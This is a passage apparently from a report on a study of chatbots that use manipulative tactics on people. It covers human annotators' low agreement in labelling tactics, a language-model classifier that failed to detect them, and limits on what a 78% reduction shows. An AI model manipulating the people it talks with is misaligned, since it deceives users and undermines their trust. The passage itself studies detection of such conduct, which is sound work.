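The researchers also tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model classifier barely agreed with them, scoring 0.01 to 0.11, and they abandoned the attempt. The 78% reduction therefore shows how much nearly ideal information about a chatbot's tactics could help. A classifier that poor would get many tags wrong, and the experiment did not test how people respond when an interface wrongly labels an honest chatbot as manipulative.
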